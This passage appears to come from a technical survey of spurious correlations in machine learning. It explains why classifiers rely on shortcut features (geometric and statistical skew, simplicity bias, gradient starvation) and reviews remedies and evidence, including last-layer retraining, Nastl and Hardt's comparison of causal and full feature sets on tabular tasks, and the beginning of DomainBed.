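Real examples differ in how clearly they show the core feature. Let $x_c$ be $y$ times a positive number, the example's clarity. A large group is more likely than a small one to include some very unclear examples. If the lowest clarity is $m$ in the majority and $M$ in the minority, the conditions become $m w_c + w_s \ge 1$ and $M w_c - w_s \ge 1$. For values like those below, the smallest weights satisfy both with equality:

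$$w_c = \frac{2}{M+m}, \qquad w_s = \frac{M-m}{M+m}$$

With $m = 0.2$ and $M = 1$, the weights are 1.67 on the core feature and 0.67 on the spurious feature, and their squares sum to 3.2. A classifier that used only the core feature would need a weight of 5, with a square of 25. Using the spurious feature as well lets the classifier handle the unclear majority examples with smaller weights. If the correlation reverses, this classifier mislabels every example with clarity below $(M-m)/2 = 0.4$, although the core feature alone would classify all of them correctly.

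Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. Let $w_{\min}$ be the smallest core weights that classify the minority with the required margin, and $w_{\text{all}}$ the smallest that do so for all examples. For a spurious feature with values $1$ and $-1$, they prove that

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1, \qquad r = \frac{\lVert w_{\min}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}$$

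In the example, $r = 0.2$, so the bounds are 0.11 and 4. These are loose, but the lower bound approaches 1 as the minority shrinks and $r$ approaches zero, and a value of 1 is enough for a reversal to reduce the margin of the hardest examples to zero.

The argument holds only if the required weights grow with the number of examples. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this growth on handwritten digits and small photographs. They suspect, but do not prove, that rare, hard examples cause it. In a related failure, a ResNet was trained on photographs of cats and dogs, most tinted blue and a few tinted green, with no correlation between tint and label. Its accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points when every test image was green. Nagarajan and colleagues trace this drop to a less visible correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

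### Stopping before convergence

Gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier so slowly that the limit may not describe a real network. In the earlier version where $x_c = y$, the limit gives the spurious feature no weight. But if we replace log loss with the similar exponential loss, $e^{-y(w_c x_c + w_s x_s)}$, every example contributes about equally to the gradient at the start of training, so $w_s$ grows $2p - 1$ times as fast as $w_c$, or 90% as fast when $p = 0.95$.

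The growth of $w_s$ stops when the pull of the majority equals that of the minority:

$$p\,e^{-w_s} = (1-p)\,e^{w_s}, \qquad \text{so} \quad w_s = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For $p = 0.95$, the spurious weight $w_s$ rises to about 1.47 and never comes back down. Its relative influence shrinks only because $w_c$ keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of the training time. The ratio $w_s/w_c$ reaches 10% when $w_c$ is 14.7 and 5% when it is 29.4, so halving the ratio means roughly squaring the training time. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$ in a wider class of tasks, and that it shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger. They call this effect a statistical skew.

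One experiment tested the effect of group imbalance separately from the effect of the data's geometry. The dataset began with equal numbers of majority and minority examples, and the majority examples were then duplicated until there were ten times as many. Duplicating examples doesn't change the geometry, so the max-margin classifier stays the same. However, a fully connected network on digits and a ResNet on photographs both relied more on the spurious feature when trained with the copies.

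### Larger models and the choice between weighting and discarding data

Increasing a model's size beyond the point where it fits all the training data often improves average accuracy. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that it can also reduce accuracy on minority groups. This effect depended on how much the majority outnumbers the minority and how clear the spurious feature's signal is. In their linear analysis, training favours the solution that memorises fewer examples, a tendency Qiao and Low later studied with label noise. The linear analysis assumes that the core feature is only partly informative, so it does not by itself explain the results on Waterbirds.

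Sagawa and colleagues also found that, for large models, discarding majority examples until the groups were balanced worked, while giving minority examples more weight failed. Weighting may fail because the max-margin conditions apply to each example whatever its weight, so changing the weights does not change the solution. Discarding most of the majority probably removes its least clear examples, which brings $m$ closer to $M$ and $w_s$ closer to zero.

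On Waterbirds, balancing the groups leaves at most 224 of the 4,795 images. In results compiled by Kirichenko and colleagues, a network trained on such a subset still had a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%. Weighting can still help in practice, probably because real training stops early. It reached 86.7% on Waterbirds in the comparison of methods in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024). Weights that balance the groups have the same effect as setting $p$ to one half, which removes the statistical skew.

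### Simplicity bias

A network can also come to rely on the spurious feature because that feature is simpler. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces that a decision boundary needs. A feature whose positive values all belong to one class needs one piece, while a "5-slab" feature, on which the classes alternate in five bands, needs four.

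In one experiment, networks were trained on data with one linear feature and many 5-slab features, whose values fall into five bands that alternate between the two classes. Each feature determined the label by itself. Shuffling a feature's values across test examples breaks its link with the label, which shows whether the networks rely on it. Shuffling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slab features at once left accuracy unchanged, even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the slab features.

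The same thing happened with images of a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck. Four standard image networks classified the images by the digit and were insensitive to the vehicle, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it could use only the vehicle.

In a further test, noise limited the simple feature to 95% accuracy, while each of the 7-slab features still allowed 100%. Even after a search over learning rates and other settings, the networks relied on the noisy feature and scored about 95% on test data from the training distribution. Simplicity bias can therefore make networks rely on a simple feature even when another feature predicts better, which keeps training from reaching ERM's ideal solution even without distribution shift.

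Shah and colleagues prove that training a one-hidden-layer network on a simplified dataset with $d$ inputs makes the weight on the linear feature larger than the weight on a 3-slab feature by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithms. Such experiments used artificial data partly because there was no general definition of a feature, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They define features for networks with one hidden layer and establish the bias in those networks.

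Newer theoretical work analyses how features compete during training. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that a two-layer convolutional network can learn the spurious feature quickly while its response to the core feature barely changes. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a label that depends on whether two binary inputs differ. Neither input is informative alone, so a linear spurious feature is much easier to learn. The spurious feature eventually suppresses the core pattern, and it always dominates when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible.

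### Gradient starvation

Under log loss, learning one feature can slow the learning of another because examples contribute less to training as the network fits them. If $\hat y$ is the network's output before conversion to a probability (the logit), the gradient of an example's loss with respect to $\hat y$ has size $1/(1+e^{y\hat y})$. This is 0.5 at the start, when $\hat y = 0$, but only 0.007 once $y\hat y = 5$. When an easy feature has made the network confidently correct on most examples, those examples contribute almost nothing to learning a harder feature.

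*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described frequent features as starving rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition, in which feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if strengthening $i$ reduces the trained network's response to $j$. The paper proves that this happens between two coupled features of unequal strength, for networks so wide that their output is approximately linear in their parameters. It compares this to learning from a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. A network can fit the book perfectly by following the arrows, and the training loss then does little to make it learn chess.

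The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with one on large logits:

$$\sum_i \log\big(1+e^{-y_i\hat y_i}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \hat y_i^2$$

The penalty limits the model's confidence, so examples it already classifies correctly using the easy feature still contribute to the gradient. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious attribute, a variant of the method with four settings to tune raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%.

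On Coloured MNIST, spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% without using environment labels. This is weaker evidence for gradient starvation than it looks. With the benchmark's flipped labels, colour alone gives 85% accuracy on the pooled training data, while spectral decoupling reached only 70.0%. The researchers chose the method's settings using the test environment, and nothing in the pooled training data would have justified that choice.

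### Predictive features and available features

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that earlier work often mixed: a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated two hidden features, mapped them into a 100-dimensional input and varied the availability of each by scaling its part of the input.

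Some reliance on the less predictive feature can be optimal, so they measured the excess over the best possible classifier:

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even when that feature was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks and relatively small in linear models. In images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a ResNet-18 was biased towards the larger shape, which may help explain why backgrounds have so much influence.

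In the linear models of Hermann and colleagues, as in the max-margin example, multiplying the spurious feature by ten divides its weight by ten and leaves every prediction the same. They derive a different result for wide two-layer networks with ReLU units, a standard non-linear component. These networks are more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$, where $a_i$ is the feature's scale and $\mu_i$ is the distance of its class means from zero, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu = 1.28$ and one that is right 85% of the time has $\mu = 1.04$, so scaling up the less accurate feature by 24% is enough to make the network more sensitive to it.

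The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its practical size. It relies on several approximations, and the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. In one experiment, the 85% feature was scaled up by a factor of 64 to produce a clear bias.

When Hermann and colleagues made the background in Waterbirds more predictive of the label, a ResNet-18's accuracy on mismatched images fell much faster than the best possible classifier's would. Making the background smaller or removing its colour improved accuracy on those images. In practice, though, a feature's availability is not entirely separate from how well it predicts the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability from the network itself and finds that it rises as the shortcut's correlation with the label increases.

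### Features a network represents and features its output uses

A network can learn to recognise birds well and still classify images by their background. Kirichenko and colleagues tested their Waterbirds networks on images of the birds against plain grey. A network trained with the usual 95% correlation between bird type and background had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on normal test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. With a training correlation of 100%, these accuracies were 38.4% and 94%. Training on grey images gave 95.5%, so the spurious background had hardly impaired the network's ability to recognise birds. The logits were roughly the sum of contributions from the bird and the background, and the background's contribution could be larger on mismatched images.

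This suggests a cheap repair, which they call deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on all the training data.
2. Discard its last layer, which turns the learned features into a prediction, and keep everything else fixed.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small dataset in which the groups are equally common.

The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent. Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group, needs group labels for the training data. Last-layer retraining needs them only for a smaller validation set.

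| Dataset | Spurious attribute | ERM | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9 | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | gender | 46.9 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| MNLI | negation words | 65.9 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | group mentioned | 55.6 | 69.9 | 70.1 |

The improvement came with a fall in average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected when the background helps prediction on the training distribution. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this type for regression. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) finds that group DRO's advantage over ERM comes mostly from better weights in the last layer. When the last layer was refitted on balanced data, the features from the two methods performed similarly.

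The Waterbirds network had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned to recognise birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images that combined a simple digit with a harder picture. When the digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer recovered the harder picture well if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but much less well if it showed a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, recovery was nearly complete for all three kinds of picture.

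Retraining the last layer can only use the features that earlier layers have kept. *Freeze then Train* (2022) argues that ERM learns the core features only if they have much less noise than the spurious ones. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) found that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer. Selecting features from all the layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

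When shape and texture conflicted, an ImageNet network classified only 21.4% of images by shape. Retraining its last layer on images without the original textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. The ranking of last-layer retraining also varied between benchmarks. In published results that Bell and colleagues reanalysed, it was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

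### Learning rates and penalties on dependence

Later work tries to change what the whole network learns. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that larger learning rates reduce reliance on spurious features across a range of datasets and architectures, without requiring group labels. They propose an explanation based on minority examples that the network gets wrong with high confidence.

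The formula for gradient starvation shows how that could work. Suppose the spurious feature points to the wrong label for a 2.5% minority of examples, and the network uses only that feature, with logits of $5$ and $-5$. The majority contributes $0.975 \times 0.007$, or about 0.007, to the gradient, while the minority contributes $0.025 \times 0.993$, or about 0.025, and so dominates. The best logit from the spurious feature alone is 3.7, so a logit of 5 is overconfident, and large steps make such overshooting more likely. This mechanism cannot operate if the training data contain no minority examples.

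Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, use an artificial dataset called Windmill, in which each point lies on the blade of a windmill. A binary variable $A$ determines the blade, and a second variable $B$ determines the distance from the centre. In normal data, $B$ takes the value of $A$, while the intervention sets $B$ at random. $A$ can always be determined from a point's position, but the boundary for $B$ is simpler. A model trained with ERM on 39,600 normal examples and 400 from the intervention predicted $A$ with 99.97% accuracy on normal data and 58.6% under the intervention.

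Their method learns separate representations for $A$ and $B$. Since $A$ and $B$ are independent under the intervention, it penalises statistical dependence between the two representations, but only on interventional examples. A second penalty keeps each representation informative about its own variable. The table shows accuracy in predicting $A$ under the intervention, by the share of training data that was interventional. "Resampled" means that observational and interventional data counted equally in training.

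| Method | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.9 | 62.8 | 60.2 |
| ERM, resampled | 73.7 | 73.6 | 70.2 |
| IRM | 78.2 | 78.6 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 80.1 | 80.4 | 71.9 |
| Dependence penalty | 87.9 | 83.2 | 67.5 |
| Dependence penalty, resampled | 88.5 | 87.9 | 78.4 |

With 1% interventional data, the penalty without resampling improves on plain ERM but not on resampled ERM. The method also requires knowing which variable the intervention changed and having labels for both.

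Sreekumar and Boddeti support this with a linear theory in which ERM always gives some weight to $B$ when predicting $A$. That weight is proportional to the noise in the measurement of $A$, so it is zero when the input shows $A$ exactly. The theory therefore explains the familiar case in which an effect adds information about the label, but not the failure on Windmill, where the effect adds none. Simplicity bias is the likelier cause of that failure.

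### Measuring which features a network uses

The most direct test is to reverse the spurious correlation and measure how far accuracy falls, but this doesn't show why it falls. Accuracy can be close to zero both for a network that never learned the core feature and for one that learned it but gave it too little weight. Retraining the last layer helps only the second network. The test also covers only the spurious features that someone thought to reverse.

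Editing the input can isolate a single feature, but it does not show how heavily a network weighs that feature relative to others. *Gradient Starvation* includes a test on blank images that kept only the reversed colour. ERM and spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, far below chance, so both networks had learned to use colour. IRM scored 49.6%, close to chance, which indicates that it had largely left colour out. With the digits restored, ERM scored 23.9% and spectral decoupling 67.2%, because spectral decoupling's response to colour was weak enough for the digit's shape to outweigh it. Edits can also introduce new cues. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a blacked-out digit resembles a 1 more than a 0, since a 1 has fewer white pixels.

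Worst-group accuracy needs no editing, but it requires a record of the groups, and a low value can have other causes. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) shows that gaps between groups can arise in balanced data without any obvious shortcut, simply because one group is harder for the model. To separate these cases, Bell and colleagues compare ERM with a version that gives each group equal weight:

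$$K = \log\frac{P(\text{worst group's labels} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst group's labels} \mid \text{ERM model})}$$

A high $K$ means that removing the incentive to use the spurious attribute helps the worst group. $K$ is 1.32 on Waterbirds and 2.39 on CelebA, but $-0.47$ on NICO++, where even the best method reached only 37.8% worst-group accuracy. NICO++ seems to be difficult mainly because of something other than the recorded spurious attribute.

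A probe, such as a logistic regression fitted to a network's internal features, shows what information is present but not whether the output depends on it. The clearest example is the networks that had 0% worst-group accuracy even though their core feature was recoverable. Measures of dependence between representations have a similar limitation. On Windmill, Sreekumar and Boddeti found a rank correlation of 0.81 between this dependence and the loss of accuracy under the intervention. Every network that lost a lot of accuracy had strong dependence, but some with strong dependence lost little.

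Measures of availability can miss a shortcut when there are several. On Waterbirds, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* identified a shortcut besides the background. Landbirds are much more common than waterbirds, so a network can do fairly well by favouring the landbird label. The measure does not detect a shortcut that develops later in training than another.

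## Evidence from tabular data: causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt compared models with and without the effects of the label as features on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks using tabular data. In all 16, models with every available feature were the most accurate, within statistical error, in both the training environments and new ones.

### Tasks, feature groups and models

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, the benchmark by Gardner and colleagues that includes the diabetes task. The other two predict health-care use and poverty from US surveys. Nastl and Hardt read research on each topic, asked a medical practitioner about the intensive-care data, and sorted the features into groups:

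- *Causal:* the feature almost certainly affects the label, and it is hard to argue that the label affects the feature.
- *Arguably causal:* the causal features, plus any whose influence on the label is plausible or may run both ways.
- *Anti-causal:* the label almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue.

Some features, such as the survey year, belong to none of these groups. The table gives the counts for six tasks.

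| Label | New environment | All | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | other racial groups | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income above $56,000 | another US region | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Voted for president | the South | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Sepsis within six hours | over 47 hours in intensive care | 40 | 39 | 5 | none |
| Death in hospital | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |
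| Correct answer on a tutoring platform (ASSISTments) | 10 other schools | 15 | 13 | 9 | none |

Few features meet the strict definition of a cause. In the income task, the four causal features are age, sex, race and place of birth. Education is only arguably causal, because it raises earnings but people also need money to pay for college.

They trained 12 kinds of model on each set of features, or 23 if the task had several training environments with enough data. These included tree ensembles, neural networks and methods such as IRM. They tried 50 settings for each kind and kept the most accurate on held-out data from the training environments. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results.

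For each feature set, they then kept the models that no other model beat on both in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy. This selection uses the test results, so it makes every feature set look slightly better than it is. The full feature set also had an extra candidate, the best result from Gardner and colleagues.

### Results

The arguably causal features did at least as well as the causal ones in all 16 tasks, again up to statistical error. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common label.

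Restricting models to causal features did not make their accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, models with all features lost significantly less accuracy than causal models between the training environments and the new one. Causal models lost less only in predicting hospital deaths, where they always predicted the majority label. Such a model's accuracy falls by exactly as much as the label's frequency, so a small loss is not evidence that it learned a stable relation.

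Five tasks had anti-causal features. In the training environments, models trained on these features alone did no better than always predicting the majority label, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding the anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks.

An informative feature can leave accuracy unchanged, because accuracy changes only when a predicted probability crosses one half. Suppose 15% of people have diabetes, and high blood pressure is three times as common among them as among everyone else. A high reading raises the probability of diabetes to 35%, so the best guess is still "no diabetes". For someone whose causes already put the risk at 30%, the same reading raises it to 56% and changes the prediction.

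On the eight tasks where IRM, V-REx and three related methods could run, none of them beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Most of their results fell between those of standard models trained on the causal features and those trained on the arguably causal features. The methods may have found a similar set of features, or they may have predicted poorly.

Algorithms that infer causes from data did not help. The PC algorithm, which uses conditional independence tests, found causes in only four of 14 tasks. For diabetes, the only cause it identified was high blood pressure, which is an effect of the disease.

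### Robustness checks and the ASSISTments exception

Some of the feature labels are probably wrong, so Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison after removing each causal feature in turn, and after adding each remaining feature in turn to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks, with four kinds of model. The robustness tests required training about 460,000 more models. The conclusions also held for balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight.

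The only feature subsets that clearly beat the full set were in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student solves a problem on the first attempt. These subsets all lacked the feature that records the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill clearly affects whether the student succeeds, so removing a causal feature helped here.

Nastl and Hardt do not explain this result, but they report that the mix of skills differs greatly between the training and test schools. One possible reason for the result is poor overlap, since a model may have learned little about skills that were rare in the training schools. Another is that the same skill is harder for students at some schools, which would mean that the label equation differs between schools.

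They also removed the non-causal features one at a time. Out-of-domain accuracy fell when they removed a person's relationship to the head of the household (for income and food stamps), the state (for high blood pressure) or the hospital (for sepsis). They suggest that these features carry information about living arrangements, economic conditions or the patients a hospital serves. They proposed these explanations after seeing the results, but the explanations fit the earlier account of proxies, and Reddy and colleagues likewise attribute the advantage of using all features to hidden confounding.

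### How much this counts against causal features

The causal sets are far from complete lists of the label's parents. For hospital deaths, the causal set contains only age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, because the practitioner's selection of vital signs counts only as arguably causal. The diabetes data do not include age, although the risk of type 2 diabetes rises with it. High blood pressure and heart disease also become more common with age, so they help predict diabetes both as effects of the disease and as proxies for age.

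The arguably causal sets have the opposite problem. In the sepsis task, this set contains 39 of the 40 features, so comparing it with the full set only tests the value of knowing the hospital, the one feature left out. The qualifier "up to statistical error" also allows for ties. The study is therefore strong evidence against using only the few features that are certain to be causes, but much weaker evidence against using all plausible causes.

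Several of the environments also break the theory's main assumption, that the label equation stays the same. The public insurance task trains on people without disabilities and tests on people with them, but disability can qualify a person for public insurance in the United States. The share with public insurance differs by 41 percentage points between the two groups. The high blood pressure task separates people by body mass index, and obesity raises blood pressure. Nastl and Hardt accept that their results do not contradict the theory, and they conclude that its assumptions rarely hold in data like these. They compare this to findings in social science that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

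In theory, causal features do better when a shift strongly disturbs the label's effects, but the study does not measure how much that happened. In simulations, Nastl and Hardt shifted the label, the features or the hidden common causes by up to ten units, with noise of standard deviation 1. Using all features was best unless the shift was large and acted only on the label's effects, in which case causal features did better. This agrees with the break-even calculation for the model with one cause and one effect.

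The choice of environments probably did not favour the full set of features. Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks where well-tuned tree models lost significant accuracy. When there was no obvious way to split the data, they picked a split that made these models lose the most accuracy.

But accuracy can fall for reasons other than an unstable feature. In the diabetes task, the tree model lost 4.48 points, while always answering "no diabetes" would have lost 4.70, because diabetes is more common in the test group. The corresponding figures for sepsis are 6.05 and 6.40. If a group's true risk rises from 10% to 15%, even a model that predicts every person's risk exactly will make more mistakes. Removing features that are effects of the label cannot prevent such a loss.

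### Do the environments share an optimal classifier?

Nastl and Hardt offer a simple explanation for their results. If all environments are positive reweightings of one another, they write, the classifier with the fewest expected errors in one environment is also the best in every other. A flexible model that uses all the features would come close to that classifier.

Whether this is true depends on the weights. Let $w(x,y)$ be the positive factor by which the new environment multiplies the frequency of each combination of features and label. Then

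$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(Y=1 \mid x)}{p_{\text{new}}(Y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{w(x,1)}{w(x,0)} \cdot \frac{p(Y=1 \mid x)}{p(Y=0 \mid x)}$$

If the weights depend only on the features, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the remark is correct. This case is covariate shift between environments that contain the same kinds of examples.

If the weights depend only on the label, that ratio is a constant $r$, and the best prediction changes for everyone whose old probability lies between $1/(1+r)$ and one half. For example, if the share of people with diabetes rises from 12% to 17%, $r$ is about 1.5, so the best prediction changes only for people whose old risk was between 40% and 50%. The old classifier is no longer optimal, but it may lose little accuracy if few people fall in that range.

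If the weights can depend on both, the remark is false. Any two distributions that give positive probability to the same combinations are positive reweightings of each other. In the earlier example, where one of two symptom scores changes sign, both environments give positive probability to every combination of scores and diagnosis, yet the ERM classifier does far worse than chance in the new one.

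Keeping the label's effects also helps when the weights depend on the features. Suppose a clinic sees only people with high blood pressure. In the example above, 35% of these people have diabetes, compared with 15% of the population. A model that includes blood pressure stays correct because it already accounts for this difference. A model that uses only the causes of diabetes underestimates the risk, because selecting people by an effect of diabetes changes the relation between diabetes and its causes.

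### Which shifts occur in tabular data

Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods on TableShift's 15 tasks. The best-tuned tree model's drop in accuracy between environments ranged from 1.25 points for income to 34.49 for ASSISTments. No method was consistently better than standard tree ensembles. Methods designed for distribution shift reduced the drop, but mainly by being less accurate in the training environments.

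Across tasks and models, the size of the loss correlated (about 0.7) with the change in the label's frequency, but had no clear relation to the paper's measures of covariate shift and concept shift. This correlation fits the diabetes and sepsis figures, but it does not establish label shift in the strict sense, because a change in the causes or in the label equation can also make a label more common.

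The result for concept shift is uninformative because the measure doesn't use the labels from the new environment. It takes a neural network trained in the training environment and compares its internal activations on inputs from the two environments. The value would be the same if every label in the new environment were reversed.

In 2023, Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, introduced WhyShift, a benchmark that uses labels from both environments to measure concept shift. They split each loss of accuracy into a part due to the features and a part due to $p(y \mid x)$. To do so, they reweight both environments to a shared distribution of features,

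$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the feature distributions in the old and new environments. The shared distribution gives most weight to the kinds of people who are common in both. Since the features are now distributed in the same way, any remaining difference in the model's accuracy comes from a change in $p(y \mid x)$.

They applied this to 169 pairs of environments in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. Changes in $p(y \mid x)$ accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 80% for the share of pairs in which such changes were the main cause. The table shows the seven settings they studied most closely. Its last column gives the share of the variation in models' accuracy in the new environment that is explained by their accuracy in the old one.

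| Label and change of environment | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to $p(y \mid x)$ | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 4% |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Long taxi ride, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 51% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 19% |
| Moved house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 37% |
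| Public insurance, New York in 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 75% |
| Income, younger to older Californians (artificial shift) | 11.2 | 0% | 84% |

When $p(y \mid x)$ changes a lot, a model's accuracy in the old environment is a poor predictor of its accuracy in the new one. The two accuracies had a correlation of 0.81 in TableShift, but that figure pools 15 tasks, so it is partly due to easy tasks tending to be easy in both environments.

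Liu and colleagues also found that $p(y \mid x)$ seems to change little between sex and race groups in several common benchmarks, one of which uses the same health survey as the diabetes task. Some of the shifts that Nastl and Hardt studied may therefore have changed $p(y \mid x)$ only slightly.

A change in $p(y \mid x)$ may come from the label equation or from a missing cause, so it is not in itself a reason to prefer causal features. Between California and Puerto Rico, $p(y \mid x)$ changed most for college-educated people in fields such as management, finance and education. Liu and colleagues suspected that language was involved and added a feature for English proficiency, which reduced the performance loss from 10.3 points to 2.1. English proficiency may raise earnings directly or be a proxy for something else. Adding the same feature made no significant difference in South Dakota.

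Adding 250 labelled examples from Puerto Rico to the training data helped more when the examples came from the group where the relation had changed than when they were a random sample.

The main findings also held in a larger version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025), which covers eight datasets, 172 pairs of environments and 45 methods. Changes in $p(y \mid x)$ were again the most common kind of shift, and methods designed for robustness were no better than ordinary ones. Details such as the type of model used inside a robust method mattered more than the set of shifts the method was designed to withstand.

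### Tests that disturb the label's effects on purpose

In natural environments, it is rarely clear which equation has changed, but an experimenter can choose which one to change. In the model with one cause and one effect, suppose the experimenter replaces the effect with random values of the same variance. The error of the ERM predictor, which gives each feature a weight of one half, rises from 0.5 to 2, while the causal predictor's error stays at 1.

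The 2008 Causation and Prediction Challenge used interventions of this general kind. *Design and Analysis of the Causation and Prediction Challenge* (Guyon, Aliferis and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of predicting a drug's effect before a patient takes it. According to the call for entries in *First International Causal Prediction Contest* (2008), the datasets came from real data or imitated it, and the task was to predict under "manipulations". Entrants predicted a yes-or-no label without seeing its test values and listed the features they had used. Manipulating one of the label's effects tests the theory's central prediction more directly than comparing US states does.

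In a simulated medical case, Pichler and Hartig (2023), *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, trained models on observational data to predict lung cancer from smoking and diet, with or without lung volume. Lung volume is a collider, so including it distorts the estimated effect of smoking. Models that included it still predicted better on new observational data.

They then tested the same models on a simulated randomised trial, in which lung volume and a hidden variable, financial constraints, no longer correlated with the treatment. The models without lung volume now did better. Because the researchers chose the causal graph and the disturbance, the result shows that the reversal can happen but not that it is common.

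The type of model mattered too. With lung volume included, a random forest had a lower error in the trial than boosted trees or a neural network, a difference Pichler and Hartig attribute to chance. Each split in a random forest can use only some of the features, so the model can attribute one feature's effect to another that correlates with it. In a separate simulation, two features had a correlation of 0.9 but only one affected the label. Of the four machine learning methods tested, the random forest attributed the largest effect to the feature that had none, while a neural network without regularisation attributed almost no effect to it.

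Comparisons on real data with known disturbances would be more informative. Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 18 papers on building clinical models that work in new populations (*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*). They report that causal methods are rarely used in practice, and they call for comparisons of available methods on both simulated and real data.

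Nastl and Hardt describe two medical cases where causal methods might help. One is a model for identifying pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home. Hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which brought their death rate below that of other patients. A model trained on these records would learn that asthma lowers the risk of death. Keeping only the causes of the label would not fix this, because asthma does affect survival and so would be kept. Patients treated at home would not get intensive care, so the model needs to take treatment into account.

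In the other case, a hospital changed its record system in 2008. Models trained on raw records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the change, but models that grouped different measurements of the same quantity remained fairly accurate. Nastl and Hardt count this as possible support for causal modelling, if the groups reflect causal relations. A simpler explanation is that grouping makes measurements from the old and new systems comparable, whether they are causes or effects of the label.

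## Evidence from image and text data: when ERM holds up and when it fails

ERM usually does about as well in new environments as methods designed for distribution shift, on images and text as well as on tabular data. It fails badly when the new environment reverses a correlation the model learned in training. Published comparisons differ partly because only some include such a reversal, and partly because researchers choose hyperparameters differently.

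### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods for classifying images from new environments, but they tested them on different datasets, with different networks and different amounts of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed to compare them under equal conditions. Its first version covered ERM and eight other methods, including IRM and group DRO, on seven image datasets. The procedure for each dataset was:

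1. Hide one environment for testing and train on the others. In PACS, for example, train on photographs, paintings and cartoons, and test on sketches.
2. For each method, train 20 models with randomly chosen settings.
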